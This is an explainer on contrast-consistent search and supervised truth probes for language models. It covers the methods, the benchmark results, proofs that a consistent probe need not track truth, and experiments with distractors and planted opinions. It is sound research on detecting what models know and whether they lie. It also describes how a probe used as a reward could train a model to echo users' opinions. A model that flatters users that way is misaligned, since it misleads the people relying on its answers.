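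So a CCS score of 0.85 does not mean an 85% chance of being right. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025) applied CCS to newer models such as Llama 3 8B in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, and they also warn that its scores are not probabilities in the classical sense. For a benchmark, the score only has to fall on the right side of 0.5. When the score is used as a reward, its size also matters, because a response that scores 0.9 gets more reinforcement than one that scores 0.6.

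### What the confidence term does

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, removed each term in turn. They used Llama-2-7b and five datasets on which CCS works well, and averaged over 30 random starting points. Without the consistency term, accuracy hardly changed on most of the datasets and fell from 87% to 81% on IMDB. Without the confidence term, accuracy fell to between 60% and 70% on all five.

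The confidence term seems to do more than prevent the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. Schouten and Bloem tried two other ways of preventing this, and neither restored the accuracy. They fixed the length of the weight vector so that it could not shrink to zero, and they removed directions along which the data do not vary.

Their explanation is that the confidence term favours directions along which activations vary a lot. A probability near 0 or 1 requires the weighted sum of the activation to be far from zero, which is easiest where activations are widely spread. The consistency term has the opposite weakness, because along a direction where activations barely vary, every probability is near 0.5 and each pair adds up to 1 almost automatically.

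Schouten and Bloem conclude that consistency should be measured relative to spread. In a good direction, the two answers vary widely between questions but mostly offset each other within a pair. The confidence term achieves this only indirectly, and it can also draw the probe towards a widely spread direction unrelated to truth.

### Which end means "true"

Multiplying the probe's weights and constant by −1 turns every probability p into 1 − p. The probabilities 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, and the score for "yes" falls from 0.85 to 0.15. The reversed probe gives the opposite answer to every question, but the loss gives no reason to reject it.

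In this example, the reversed probe even has the lower loss, 0.02 against 0.05, because the original probabilities add up to slightly more than 1 and the confidence term uses the smaller of the two. The difference does not depend on which answer is right. When the probabilities add up to exactly 1, as 0.9 and 0.1 do, both versions of the probe have the same loss.

CCS therefore finds a direction but does not identify which end means "true". For their accuracy figures, Burns and colleagues tried both possibilities on each test set and reported the better one. This uses one bit of information from the test labels and raises the chance baseline. On a test set of 400 questions, coin flips would average about 52% instead of 50%, because any score below 50% gets reversed.

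The same correction raises the accuracy of random probes much more than that of coin flips. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* tested untrained probes with random weights, which averaged 75% accuracy on some easy datasets after the correction. In a reply to the post, one of the inventors of CCS pointed out that going from 75% to 95% still removes four fifths of the errors, and doubted that random probes would do so well on most models and datasets.

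In principle, logic can identify the probe's true and false ends without labels. Suppose the probe puts "cats are mammals" at one end and "Paris is in Italy" at the other. If the probe tracks truth, exactly one of these statements is true, so "cats are mammals and Paris is in Italy" must be false. The end where the probe puts this combined statement is therefore the false end. Burns and colleagues describe this method in an appendix, but it works only if the model can evaluate combined statements.

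In practice, a few labelled examples are enough to choose the probe's direction. If a probe is right on 70% of questions when pointed the right way, choosing the direction that gets more of 25 labelled questions right will give the wrong one only about 2% of the time. EleutherAI chose the direction with the higher AUROC on labelled examples. *CCS-Lib* (Laurito, Belrose and colleagues, 2025), a software package for fitting such probes, uses Platt scaling, which adjusts the scores with a multiplier and an offset and reverses the probe if the multiplier is negative.

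Researchers can correct a reversed probe after a benchmark, but using one in training would reward false answers. Suppose a correctly oriented probe gives a true answer a reward of 0.85 and a false one 0.15. Reversing it swaps the two rewards, so the false answer scores 0.7 higher. With β at 0.1 as before, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the false answer over the true one by e⁷, or about 1,100. Someone therefore has to settle the probe's direction before training starts, which requires human judgement in an otherwise label-free method.

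### The 2022 experiments

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models, all small and old by current standards. RoBERTa and DeBERTa are encoders, built to analyse text rather than write it. GPT-J predicts the next token, as current chat models do. T5, UnifiedQA and T0 combine an encoder that reads the input with a decoder that writes the output.

The ten datasets covered film and product reviews, news and encyclopedia topics, story completion, yes-or-no questions, everyday physical reasoning, and whether one text implies or answers another. The researchers drew 1,000 examples each from most of the datasets, fitted the probe on 60% and tested it on the rest. They phrased each task in about nine ways and averaged the results.

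"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" compared CCS with two alternatives. The first was the model's zero-shot answer, the one it gives the higher probability when the prompt has no worked examples. Models often favour one answer regardless of the question, so the paper shifted the cutoff until each answer came up half the time, which raised average zero-shot accuracy from 62.8% to 67.2%. The second was a supervised probe on the same activations, which the paper treated as an upper limit on CCS's accuracy.

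| Model | Zero-shot | CCS | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| T0 | 90.5% | 77.6% | 90.5% |
| Average without T0 | 67.2% | 71.2% | 83.7% |

CCS beat the zero-shot answers by 4 points on average, excluding T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. Most of that gain came from T5, and the other four models gained just under 2 points on average. CCS's accuracy also varied about half as much between differently worded prompts as zero-shot accuracy did.

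CCS's gap to the supervised probe is larger than its gain over zero-shot answers. The gap averages 12.5 points and is widest for RoBERTa, at 17.7, and GPT-J, at 16.4. The supervised probe used the same activations, so CCS failed to find much of the information they contained about the correct answers.

GPT-J's result matters most for current chat models, and it was the weakest of the six models' results, at 61.7% accuracy (chance is 50%). *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* traced part of the problem to the choice of layer. Burns and colleagues used the last layer, where GPT-J's activations mainly serve to predict the next token. Adding a phrase such as "That's right!" after the answer made CCS perform much worse at that layer, though a supervised probe still worked. CCS was less affected by these additions when it used activations from eight layers earlier.

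A separate test supports the claim that CCS can find information missing from a model's output. Burns and colleagues gave DeBERTa product reviews with the sentiment label in the middle of the text, a format its outputs were not designed for. Predictions from its outputs were right 71.6% of the time, while CCS was right 93.7%.

The direction that CCS found also carried over between tasks. A probe fitted only to Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy on the other datasets, slightly better than probes fitted to each dataset separately. This makes it unlikely that CCS was only picking up a quirk of each dataset. The researchers had to normalise the activations separately for each new dataset, so using such a probe on a new kind of question still requires a batch of similar questions.

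#### Misleading prompts

Burns and colleagues also tested whether CCS still works when a model's outputs become less accurate. They began the prompt with absurd questions and answers, including one that gave the square root of a banana as 42 and another that placed the 1992 Olympics on the moon. A model that imitates its context should then continue with wrong answers.

Most of the models were hardly affected, but UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%, when it used activations from UnifiedQA's encoder. With activations from the decoder, which are closer to the output, it fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, nearly as large a drop as in zero-shot accuracy.

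Burns and colleagues report in a footnote that correct answers at the start of the prompt had much the same effect as absurd ones, so the prefix may have lowered accuracy simply because it made the prompt unusual. The test shows that a probe on the right layer can be more robust than a model's output, but it does not show that CCS can detect a lie. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test actively deceptive models.

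#### Results on a later model

In Schouten and Bloem's tests on Llama-2-7b, the accuracy of CCS depended heavily on the dataset. It reached 99% on statements about which country a city is in and 93% on Amazon reviews, but only 59% on COPA, which asks for the more likely cause or effect of an event, and 54% on RTE. On SNLI, another dataset about what sentences imply, it averaged 71%, with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points across random initializations, so a single probe could have been anything from useless to good.

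### The top principal component

Burns and colleagues also tried a simpler method that has no consistency or confidence loss. For each pair, it subtracts the normalised "no" activation from the normalised "yes" activation. This largely cancels out the subject of the question and should leave mainly truth. The method then finds the top principal component, which is the direction along which the differences vary most. In the cat and Paris example, the differences are (0, 2) and (0, −2), so this direction is (0, 1). The answer to each question depends on whether its difference is positive or negative along this direction.

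This method averaged 70.1%, only about 1 point less than CCS. Most of CCS's accuracy may therefore come from writing the questions as contrast pairs rather than from its special loss, as *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) also argues.

EleutherAI showed why the two methods are so similar. If A is the score of the "yes" text along some direction and B the score of the "no" text, then

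Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 · Cov(A, B)

The first two terms are large when scores are spread out, which is similar to what the confidence loss encourages. The last term is large when A tends to be high where B is low, which is a form of consistency. If A and B each have a variance of 1, the total is 4 when they always move in opposite directions (a covariance of −1) and 0 when they always move together (a covariance of 1).

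But a direction can also rank first because of spread alone. Suppose that A and B are uncorrelated along some other direction, each with a variance of 5. The total is 10, so this direction ranks above the consistent one. Schouten and Bloem found cases that fit this pattern when they read activations at the full stop after the answer instead of at the answer itself. On statements about cities, the top principal component was right 51% of the time, while the second was right 97% of the time. On Amazon reviews, the figures were 53% and 92%.

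They correct this by subtracting the spread, which leaves only −2 · Cov(A, B). The unrelated direction then scores 0 and the consistent one scores 2. This restored accuracy to 99% on cities and 93% on Amazon reviews, and because the calculation has a single solution, the result does not depend on a random starting point. On the datasets where CCS was unreliable, however, removing this randomness did not solve the underlying problem, and accuracy fell between that of the best and worst CCS runs.

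*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) shows that the principal component method needs a label only to choose which end of its direction represents truth. Let dᵢ be the difference between the two activations in pair i. The method depends only on the sum of the products dᵢdᵢᵀ. Swapping the two texts changes dᵢ to −dᵢ, but the minus signs cancel in the product. The method therefore finds the same direction even if someone scrambles which text in each pair counts as true.

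Writing contrast pairs may still require factual knowledge. Vicidomini used pairs such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", and writing them requires knowing that exactly one is true. Yes-or-no pairs avoid this requirement, but they again require removing the effect of the final word.

Vicidomini's single direction worked well for familiar facts of a similar kind and much less well for varied material. With the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B, it scored an AUROC of 0.94 on 45 pairs of common facts, compared with 0.99 for a supervised probe. On a mixture of two larger datasets, it scored 0.64, compared with 0.84 for the probe.

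### VINC

In spring 2023, a team at EleutherAI and elsewhere tried to make CCS more robust with a method called VINC, for variance, invariance and negative covariance. Variance and negative covariance are the two parts of the principal component method. Invariance is a new requirement that a direction give similar scores to different wordings of the same statement.

The team wrote each statement and its negation in several ways. VINC then adds up three matrices, each with an adjustable weight:

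- A_variance = Cov(X⁺) + Cov(X⁻)
- A_consistency = −Cov(X⁺, X⁻) − Cov(X⁻, X⁺)
- A_invariance = −(the average covariance among paraphrases of the same statement)

Here X⁺ contains the average activation over all the paraphrases of each statement, and X⁻ contains the same averages for the negations. VINC looks for the direction v of length 1 that maximizes vᵀAv, where A is the weighted sum of the three matrices.

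Setting the derivative to zero, with the length of v held at 1, gives Av = λv. The solutions v are the eigenvectors of A, and each λ is the corresponding eigenvalue. Since vᵀAv then equals λ, the best direction is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. Standard software finds it directly, without the repeated runs of gradient descent that CCS uses. The matrix can also be updated as new activations arrive, which EleutherAI noted would make VINC efficient to use during training.

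The invariance term can correct the mistake described above. Suppose the direction with a total of 10 depends mainly on wording, so its scores vary by 8 among paraphrases, while scores along the truth direction vary by only 0.2. With all weights set to 1, the totals are now 2 and 3.8, and VINC chooses the truth direction.

A later version, VINC-S, adds a term that uses labelled examples when available. This term rewards directions that separate the average activation of true statements from that of false ones. Using the term alone gives a supervised probe called difference in means.

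EleutherAI tested these methods on models fine-tuned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". The team fitted probes to easy questions with Alice's name and tested them on harder questions with Bob's. On AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect score, the best versions of VINC-S averaged 0.648 over all layers, compared with 0.63 for difference in means and 0.611 for the principal component method.

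The contribution of each term surprised the team. Paraphrase invariance might have helped slightly. Variance, which they had considered unprincipled, was important. Negation consistency, the idea CCS is built on, made the results worse when the team averaged over all layers, and the best settings did not include it.

The comparison was not entirely fair to the method, because the team read activations after a proposed answer, and the developers had not fine-tuned these models on that position. Even so, EleutherAI found no evidence that any of the methods generalised predictably better than the others, and judged the project's empirical work "largely unsuccessful".

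## Why a consistent probe need not track truth

CCS assumes that few features other than truth give opposite ratings to the "yes" and "no" answers to a question. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no feature of the question can do this. They also showed that CCS and similar methods find such features in practice.

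### The proof

Choose any rule h that assigns 1 or 0 to each question. For example, h could be 1 if the question mentions an animal and 0 if it doesn't. Now take a probe that gives the "yes" text a probability of p⁺ = h and the "no" text a probability of p⁻ = 1 − h. The consistency loss is

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² = (h − (1 − (1 − h)))² = (h − h)² = 0

and the confidence loss is

min(p⁺, p⁻)² = min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

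because either h or 1 − h is always 0. Neither loss can be negative, so no probe can do better. The probe's score for "yes" is 0.5 · (h + 1 − (1 − h)) = h, so it answers "yes" to every question that mentions an animal and "no" to all the others.

If h is 1 whenever "yes" is the right answer, the probe tracks truth perfectly. Its loss is also zero, so minimizing the loss does not favor it over the animal probe.

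A second theorem extends this to imperfect probes. Any probe can be changed to give any chosen set of answers without changing its loss. Wherever the probe disagrees with those answers, each of its two probabilities p is replaced with 1 − p. This requires a small correction to the confidence loss, making probabilities near 1 count as much as those near 0, so that reversing a probe doesn't change its loss.

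### What a linear probe can pick up

The proof assumes that the probe can return any probability for any text. A linear probe can't, because it has to calculate its probabilities from a weighted sum of the activation. (It also can't reach exactly 0 or 1, but it can get as close as needed with large weights.)

The probe's rating has to change between the two texts in a pair. A direction that represents only "mentions an animal" has the same value in both texts, so p⁺ = p⁻ and the consistency loss is high. A linear animal probe needs a direction that combines whether the text mentions an animal with the final word, with one sign for "animal, yes" and "no animal, no" and the opposite sign for the other two cases. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* cites evidence that language models form directions for such combinations. Truth is also such a combination, because whether "Is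 Paris in Italy? No" is true depends on both the question and the final word.

For example, suppose someone adds the word "banana" to half the prompts and "shed" to the other half. Each activation has three numbers, which represent the answer, truth, and the combination of the added word and the answer:

| Question (added word) | "Yes" activation | "No" activation | Difference after normalisation |
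|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? (banana) | (5, 1, 3) | (−5, −1, −3) | (0, 2, 6) |
| Is Paris in Italy? (banana) | (5, −1, 3) | (−5, 1, −3) | (0, −2, 6) |
| Is the Sun a star? (shed) | (5, 1, −3) | (−5, −1, 3) | (0, 2, −6) |
| Is Rome in Spain? (shed) | (5, −1, −3) | (−5, 1, 3) | (0, −2, −6) |

The average "yes" activation is (5, 0, 0), so subtracting it removes the effect of the answer word but leaves the third number unchanged. That number varies three times as much as truth does. CCS's confidence loss and the principal component method both favour directions with a wide spread, so both would tend to separate bananas from sheds.

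Small training sets loosen the restriction further. GPT-J's activations have 4,096 numbers, and Burns and colleagues fitted most of their probes to about 600 pairs. With more weights than texts, a linear probe can usually match almost any even split of its training questions. Such a probe would fail on new questions, but CCS probes often work on new datasets, so they must be finding something more general. What they find depends on the model, the prompt and how the optimiser searches, because the loss doesn't determine it.

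### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues tested this with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and two versions of T5, one of them fine-tuned to follow instructions. Besides CCS, they tried the principal component method and k-means, which sorts the differences within pairs into two clusters. They fitted each type of probe from 50 random starting points.

The first experiment added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews. On Chinchilla, the accuracy of every unsupervised method at classifying the reviews' sentiment fell to 50%, which is chance. The principal component method and k-means instead accurately separated prompts by the added word, as did many of the CCS probes, some perfectly. Supervised probes could still classify the sentiment, so the activations still contained it. The instruction-tuned T5 was less affected by the added words.

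Real data rarely contain random inserted words like "banana", but they often contain opinions. In the next experiment, the prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and included a randomly chosen opinion from her about each review. The unsupervised probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately, but not the sentiment of the review. For the instruction-tuned T5, the effect was clear only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

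The probes may not have found a representation of what Alice believes. The researchers point out that a probe could get the same result by checking whether Alice's word ("positive" or "negative") matched the proposed answer. This difference matters little if the probe is used as a reward, because either kind of probe would give higher scores for agreeing with Alice.

In a subtler version, the prompt showed Alice naming the topics of other texts but not the text in question, with the explanation that she always gave the wrong answer for companies because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes for Chinchilla gave the answer Alice would give, though they differed from the rest only in their random starting points. The two simpler methods remained accurate. When Laurito and colleagues repeated the experiment on three other models, ordinary CCS remained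 accurate too, so this experiment is weaker evidence than the others.

#### Changing the instructions

Farquhar and colleagues also varied the prompt without adding a distraction. They tested three prompts on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. The first only asked whether an answer was true. The second also told the model to read questions literally and avoid common myths. The third attributed the answers to a Professor Smith who had received those instructions. On Chinchilla, unsupervised probes were less accurate with the first prompt.

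Laurito and colleagues ran a similar test on Mistral-7B with CommonClaim, a dataset of true and false claims:

| Method | Plain prompt | Literal instructions | Professor Smith |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 66% | 73% | 76% |
| Top principal component | 66% | 79% | 79% |
| Supervised probe | 81% | 81% | 81% |

The supervised probe did equally well with all three prompts, so information about truth was available each time. The wording affected how well the unsupervised methods found it. Someone without labels could not tell which prompt worked best.

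### Twenty directions

Fabien Roger's 2023 analysis, *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, is more favorable to CCS. He tested UnifiedQA and GPT-J, using only datasets on which a supervised probe reached at least 90% accuracy. A single CCS probe fitted to all these datasets together was nearly as accurate as separate probes for each one. CCS therefore finds something the datasets share, although Roger cautioned that nobody knew whether it was what the model believed.

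He then tested whether the direction was unique by fitting 20 CCS probes in sequence, requiring each one's direction to be at right angles to all the earlier ones. Average accuracy declined only slightly. On UnifiedQA, for example, it was 92% for the first probe and 91% for the second. Combinations of these directions often worked too, so Roger estimated that picking the right one would take at least 20 bits of information, one per direction for whether to include it. Burns's 2022 post had guessed that one to three bits would be enough.

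One of the inventors of CCS replied that 20 directions need not represent 20 different features. Suppose all true statements have the activation (1, 1, …, 1) and all false ones have (−1, −1, …, −1). Each coordinate alone then separates true from false perfectly. The corresponding directions are orthogonal, but they all classify every statement the same way.

This reply seems right but incomplete. Counting directions cannot show how many distinct features there are. Knowing how often the probes disagree would be more informative, particularly on questions where the truth differs from what people believe. The original benchmarks contain few such questions, so probes for truth and for popular opinion could score almost equally well on those benchmarks.

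### Negated statements

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested probes on simple sentences and their negations, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The probes read activations from three late layers of Meta's LLaMA 30B.

They started with supervised probes, which they trained on statements about other subjects, with almost no negations among them:

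| Tested on | Accuracy across the three layers |
|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% |
| Negated scientific facts | 37–41% |
| Facts about companies | 72–77% |
| Negated facts about companies | 43–56% |

Accuracy well below 50% suggests that the probes often gave a sentence and its negation the same rating. A probe that detects whether "earth", "orbit" and "sun" belong together would do this, because adding "doesn't" barely changes the association. The researchers then added the original versions of the test sentences to the training data, along with negated statements about the other subject. Accuracy on negations rose only to 53–63%.

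CCS's loss penalises giving both sentences the same rating, but the CCS probes had mostly learned to detect negation. At the last layer, the probes gave ordinary sentences an average probability of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04. Their losses were very low, between 0.003 and 0.013 in the reported runs, yet their accuracy ranged from 50% to 57%.

Normalisation should have prevented this, but the reported probes were small neural networks, which can detect differences between two groups even when their averages are equal. Such differences would have been harder to detect with a linear probe, although Levinstein and Herrmann say the other variants they tried gave similar results.

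### Consistency and belief

Levinstein and Herrmann accept that better normalisation might hide negation from the probe. Their main objection would still apply. For any statement x and any property P,

Pr(x and P) + Pr(not x, or not P) = 1

If P is "commonly believed", a probe could track whether statements are both true and commonly believed, and its probabilities would still add up to 1. It could also ignore truth and track what most people believe. Schouten and Bloem also note that this kind of consistency is expected of any yes-or-no variable.

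For the question "Do people use only 10% of their brains?", a probe for popular opinion might give "yes" 0.9 and "no" 0.1, while a truth probe gives "yes" 0.1 and "no" 0.9. Both have a CCS loss of 0.01.

The other objection is that even a probe that is always right may not show what a model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann compare such a probe to an investor who makes perfect forecasts by reversing the predictions of an uncle who is always wrong about share prices. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's opinions, but he believes the opposite. A probe could likewise extract correct answers from information that the model uses in some other way, or not at all.

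Levinstein and Herrmann therefore adopt Harding's three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent truth. The pattern must contain information about truth, the model must use it to perform its task, and it must be possible for the pattern to be wrong. A probe's accuracy is evidence only for the first condition. Levinstein and Herrmann think beliefs could help a language model predict text, but that experiments will have to settle whether models have them.

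CCS's loss also pushes the probe's probabilities towards 0 and 1. Changing 0.6 for "yes" and 0.4 for "no" to 0.99 and 0.01 lowers the loss from 0.16 to 0.0001, even if the model is unsure.

Measuring belief remains a problem even with better models. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested four lie detectors in *Did you lie?* and concluded that they still could not support high-confidence claims about what models believe.

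### Normalising in clusters

Laurito and colleagues developed cluster normalisation to stop distractions such as "banana" and "shed" from misleading the probe. It changes only the preparation of the activations:

1. Average the two activations in each contrast pair. This largely cancels out truth and the answer word, which have opposite effects on the two texts, but leaves features that both texts share, such as the added word.
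2. Sort the pairs into clusters with similar averages. The algorithm chooses the number of clusters.
3. Normalise the "yes" and "no" activations separately within each cluster.
4. Fit CCS or another unsupervised probe as usual.

In the earlier example, this would put the "banana" questions in one cluster and the "shed" questions in another. In the "banana" cluster, the third number is 3 for every "yes" text and −3 for every "no" text. Subtracting the cluster's own averages makes this number 0 throughout the cluster. The truth values remain, because "yes" is the right answer to only one of the two questions in the cluster.

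The method recovered much of the lost accuracy on Mistral-7B:

| Distraction | Method | Ordinary normalisation | Cluster normalisation | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Random words | Top principal component | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| Alice's opinion | Top principal component | 68% | 69% | 85% |

Alice's opinion generally had less effect in these experiments than in Farquhar and colleagues' work. On Mistral-7B, only a few of the ordinary CCS probes followed her opinion, although their average accuracy was close to chance.

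Cluster normalisation made almost no difference in the test with Professor Smith. As Laurito and colleagues say, the test had no distracting feature to remove, and the method cannot distinguish what a model knows from what it would attribute to a person it is imitating. This is the human simulator problem, which matters more for rewards than stray words do.

Canavan and colleagues later tried the method with Llama 3.1 8B on maths problems in which the prompt mentioned a professor's answer. They found no appreciable improvement for either CCS or the principal component method.

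### Adding more consistency constraints

Perhaps complementary probabilities are too weak a requirement. Truth also obeys other rules, such as that if two statements are true, the statement joining them with "and" must be true. A probe that separates bananas from sheds would soon break this rule, because the word at the end of a prompt has no logical connection to the question in the prompt. ICM, which Wen and colleagues found far more accurate than CCS, already uses such rules.

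Logical rules can even exclude some probes that track popular opinion. Suppose that in a group of three, Ann and Ben believe statement A, and Ben and Cara believe statement B. A majority believes each statement, but only Ben believes both. A probe that tracked majority opinion would rate each statement true but "A and B" false, which is inconsistent.

The rules cannot exclude Ben, because his beliefs are perfectly consistent, though they may be wrong. Farquhar and colleagues expect more elaborate methods to avoid the banana problem but still confuse a model's knowledge with its simulation of someone else's beliefs. They also reject Burns's argument that there will be only a few such candidates to check. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text. There could be far more of these representations than the handful Burns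 expected, although Farquhar and colleagues argue this conceptually and have not counted them.

### Stress tests on harder data

The most thorough recent test covers a wider range of methods than CCS. Canavan and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks are unrealistically easy because truth is the most prominent feature, right and wrong answers are equally common, and every question has an answer that the model could know. They built datasets that lacked each of these advantages and tested methods on Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

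They tested CCS, the principal component method and bootstrapped prompting, in which a model repeatedly labels examples using its own previous labels. They also tested easy-to-hard probes, which learn from labelled answers to easy questions, in this case about which of two numbers is larger. They then tried combining CCS with these easy labels, and combining the scores of 128 or 256 probes.

#### Prominent features other than truth

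One dataset asked which of two solutions to a maths problem was correct. In some versions, the prompt gave a professor's answer, which was right only half the time. Including this answer lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Adding exclamation marks and other punctuation to one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its verb tense by less than 2. The professor's opinion was probably the most prominent of these features to the model.

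Another dataset, LIAR, contains political statements that fact-checkers have rated. Although the prompt asked whether each statement was factually correct, the predictions of nearly every method matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. Only combinations of many principal components avoided this. They didn't help on a third dataset, which contains online comments. There, most methods detected toxicity at least as well as they detected sexual content, which the prompt asked about.

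#### Unbalanced training data

The researchers also varied the share of correct maths solutions in the training data. When every solution was correct, CCS and the principal component method did much worse than with balanced data, in line with *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*. When every solution was wrong, both methods unexpectedly did as well as with balanced data, or better. Subtracting the averages should have removed the truth value in both cases, so the usual explanation of normalisation is incomplete.

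The results were worse on a more practical task, distinguishing safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, no method that used these examples had an AUROC above 0.75. The easy-to-hard probe avoided the imbalance because it was trained only on questions about numbers. Its AUROC was 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 on the smaller one.

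#### Questions without a factual answer

The last test mixed maths solutions with political value judgements, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give extreme scores to the maths solutions and middling scores to the political claims. The researchers measured this as

relative confidence = ½ · Var(maths scores) / Var(all scores)

where the two kinds of question have equal weight. This is 0.5 if both have the same distribution of scores, and approaches 1 if the political scores all cluster around the average maths score. If both have the same average but the maths scores have a variance of 1 and the political scores 0.25, for example, it is 0.5/0.625, or 0.8.

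Every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method scored below 0.6, although some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths questions. CCS mainly separated maths from politics. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) add in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that bootstrapped prompting ended up marking all politically liberal answers as correct.

No method did reliably well on all three challenges. The researchers did not test methods that fine-tune the model, as ICM can, and they acknowledge that some of the mixtures were artificial. But opinions in prompts, uneven data and questions of value are common in the conversations used to train chatbots.

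### When the probe supplies the reward

Using such a probe as a reward would train its mistakes into the policy. Suppose the popular answer is right on 90 out of 100 questions, and a probe has learned to track popular opinion, so it is 90% accurate. The policy starts with 95 right answers because it rejects the popular answer on five of the ten questions where that answer is wrong. If training succeeds completely, the policy will give the popular answer every time. Its agreement with the probe will rise from 95% to 100%, while its accuracy will fall from 95% to 90%.

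The probe's ten mistakes would do less damage if they were random, because they would contain little pattern for the policy to learn. Popular misconceptions do have a pattern, and it already appears in the policy's training text.

A probe that follows opinions in the prompt, like the probes that followed Alice, would give a higher reward for agreeing with whatever the user had just said. A score that marks every liberal answer as correct would teach the policy to take sides on questions that have no factual answer.

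Developers can check for some of these faults before training by inserting opinions at random into questions with known answers and seeing whether the probe's scores follow the opinions. This check requires some labelled questions and can reveal only the distractions that someone has thought to test for. Canavan and colleagues warn that where nobody has the right answers, an unsupervised method could fail unnoticed until it caused serious harm.

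## Probes trained with labels and how far they generalise

A supervised probe is trained on statements labelled true or false. The labels determine which end of the probe's scale means "true" and rule out many features that CCS can find instead of truth. For example, a probe that separates questions about animals from all the others can have a perfect CCS loss, but it will disagree with about half the labels.

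Labels can rule out a feature only if it disagrees with some of them. Suppose a researcher labels 200 statements, and public opinion happens to be right about all of them. A probe for truth and a probe for public opinion will fit these labels equally well. The researcher can separate the two by adding 20 popular misconceptions labelled false, since the opinion probe will get all 20 wrong, but this requires knowing that they are misconceptions.

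Random slips do less harm. Suppose a labeller reverses a random share e of the labels. If a statement has probability p of being true, given its activation, it gets the label "true" with probability

e + (1 − 2e) · p

With a random label error rate e of 0.1, a probability of 0.95 becomes 0.86 and one of 0.05 becomes 0.14. The order doesn't change, so a probe fitted to enough of these labels will rank statements correctly but give probabilities too close to 0.5. Consistent mistakes are worse because the probe learns to reproduce them. For example, if a labeller accepts any claim that comes with a citation, the probe learns to detect citations.

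Supervised probes need few labels. In *From Signals to Transfer* (2026), Srey, Wu and colleagues trained linear probes to predict whether a model's answer is correct, and found that most of the benefit came from the first 128 to 256 examples. The source of the labels mattered more than their number. Labels from another language model's judgements produced better probes than labels based on word overlap with a reference answer. The researchers caution that even their best results measure agreement with the labelling method, which is not quite the same as correctness.

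In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict GPT-4o's verdicts on whether a response met a given criterion. In an audit, people agreed with 90.9% of GPT-4o's verdicts, weighted by importance. Most disagreements concerned qualities such as completeness and clarity. A probe trained on these verdicts learns GPT-4o's preferences about these qualities as well as its knowledge.

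### Common types of supervised probe

**Logistic regression** calculates a probability from an activation x, using weights w and a constant b, and compares it with the label y, which is 1 for true and 0 for false:

p = σ(w · x + b)

loss = −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p) + λ‖w‖²

If the probe gives a statement a probability of 0.88, the first two terms add up to 0.13 if the label is "true" and 2.1 if it is "false". The last term penalises large weights. Without it, if a probe separated the training statements perfectly, training could keep lowering the loss by enlarging the weights until every probability was close to 0 or 1.

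**Difference in means** subtracts the average activation of the false statements from that of the true ones:

w = μ_true − μ_false

A statement's score is w · x. This gives a ranking, which Platt scaling can convert into probabilities.

**Linear discriminant analysis** also takes account of how much activations vary among statements with the same label. It multiplies the difference in means by the inverse of their covariance matrix Σ:

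w = Σ⁻¹(μ_true − μ_false)

Suppose the activations of true and false statements differ on average by 3 in their first number and by 1 in their second. Within each group, the two numbers vary independently, with variances of 9 and 0.1. Difference in means gives them weights of 3 and 1, while linear discriminant analysis gives them weights of 0.33 and 10. The linear discriminant probe will be more accurate on these statements because it relies mostly on the second number, which varies much less within each group. But if the second number differs between true and false statements only on the topics in the training set, the difference-in-means probe will do better on new topics.

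These probes read one activation, but a response has many tokens. A researcher can score only the last token or average the scores of all the tokens. Scoring every token also lets the researcher display which words scored high or low, as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

An **attention probe** learns which tokens to emphasise. It has two vectors, q for choosing tokens and v for scoring them:

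a_j = exp(q · x_j) / Σ_k exp(q · x_k)

score = Σ_j a_j (v · x_j)

Suppose three tokens have scores v · x of −1, −1 and 3, and values of q · x of 0, 0 and 2. The third token gets 79% of the weight, so the weighted sum is 2.15, compared with a plain average of 0.33. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a larger version that passes the activations through a small neural network, then adds up several such scores.

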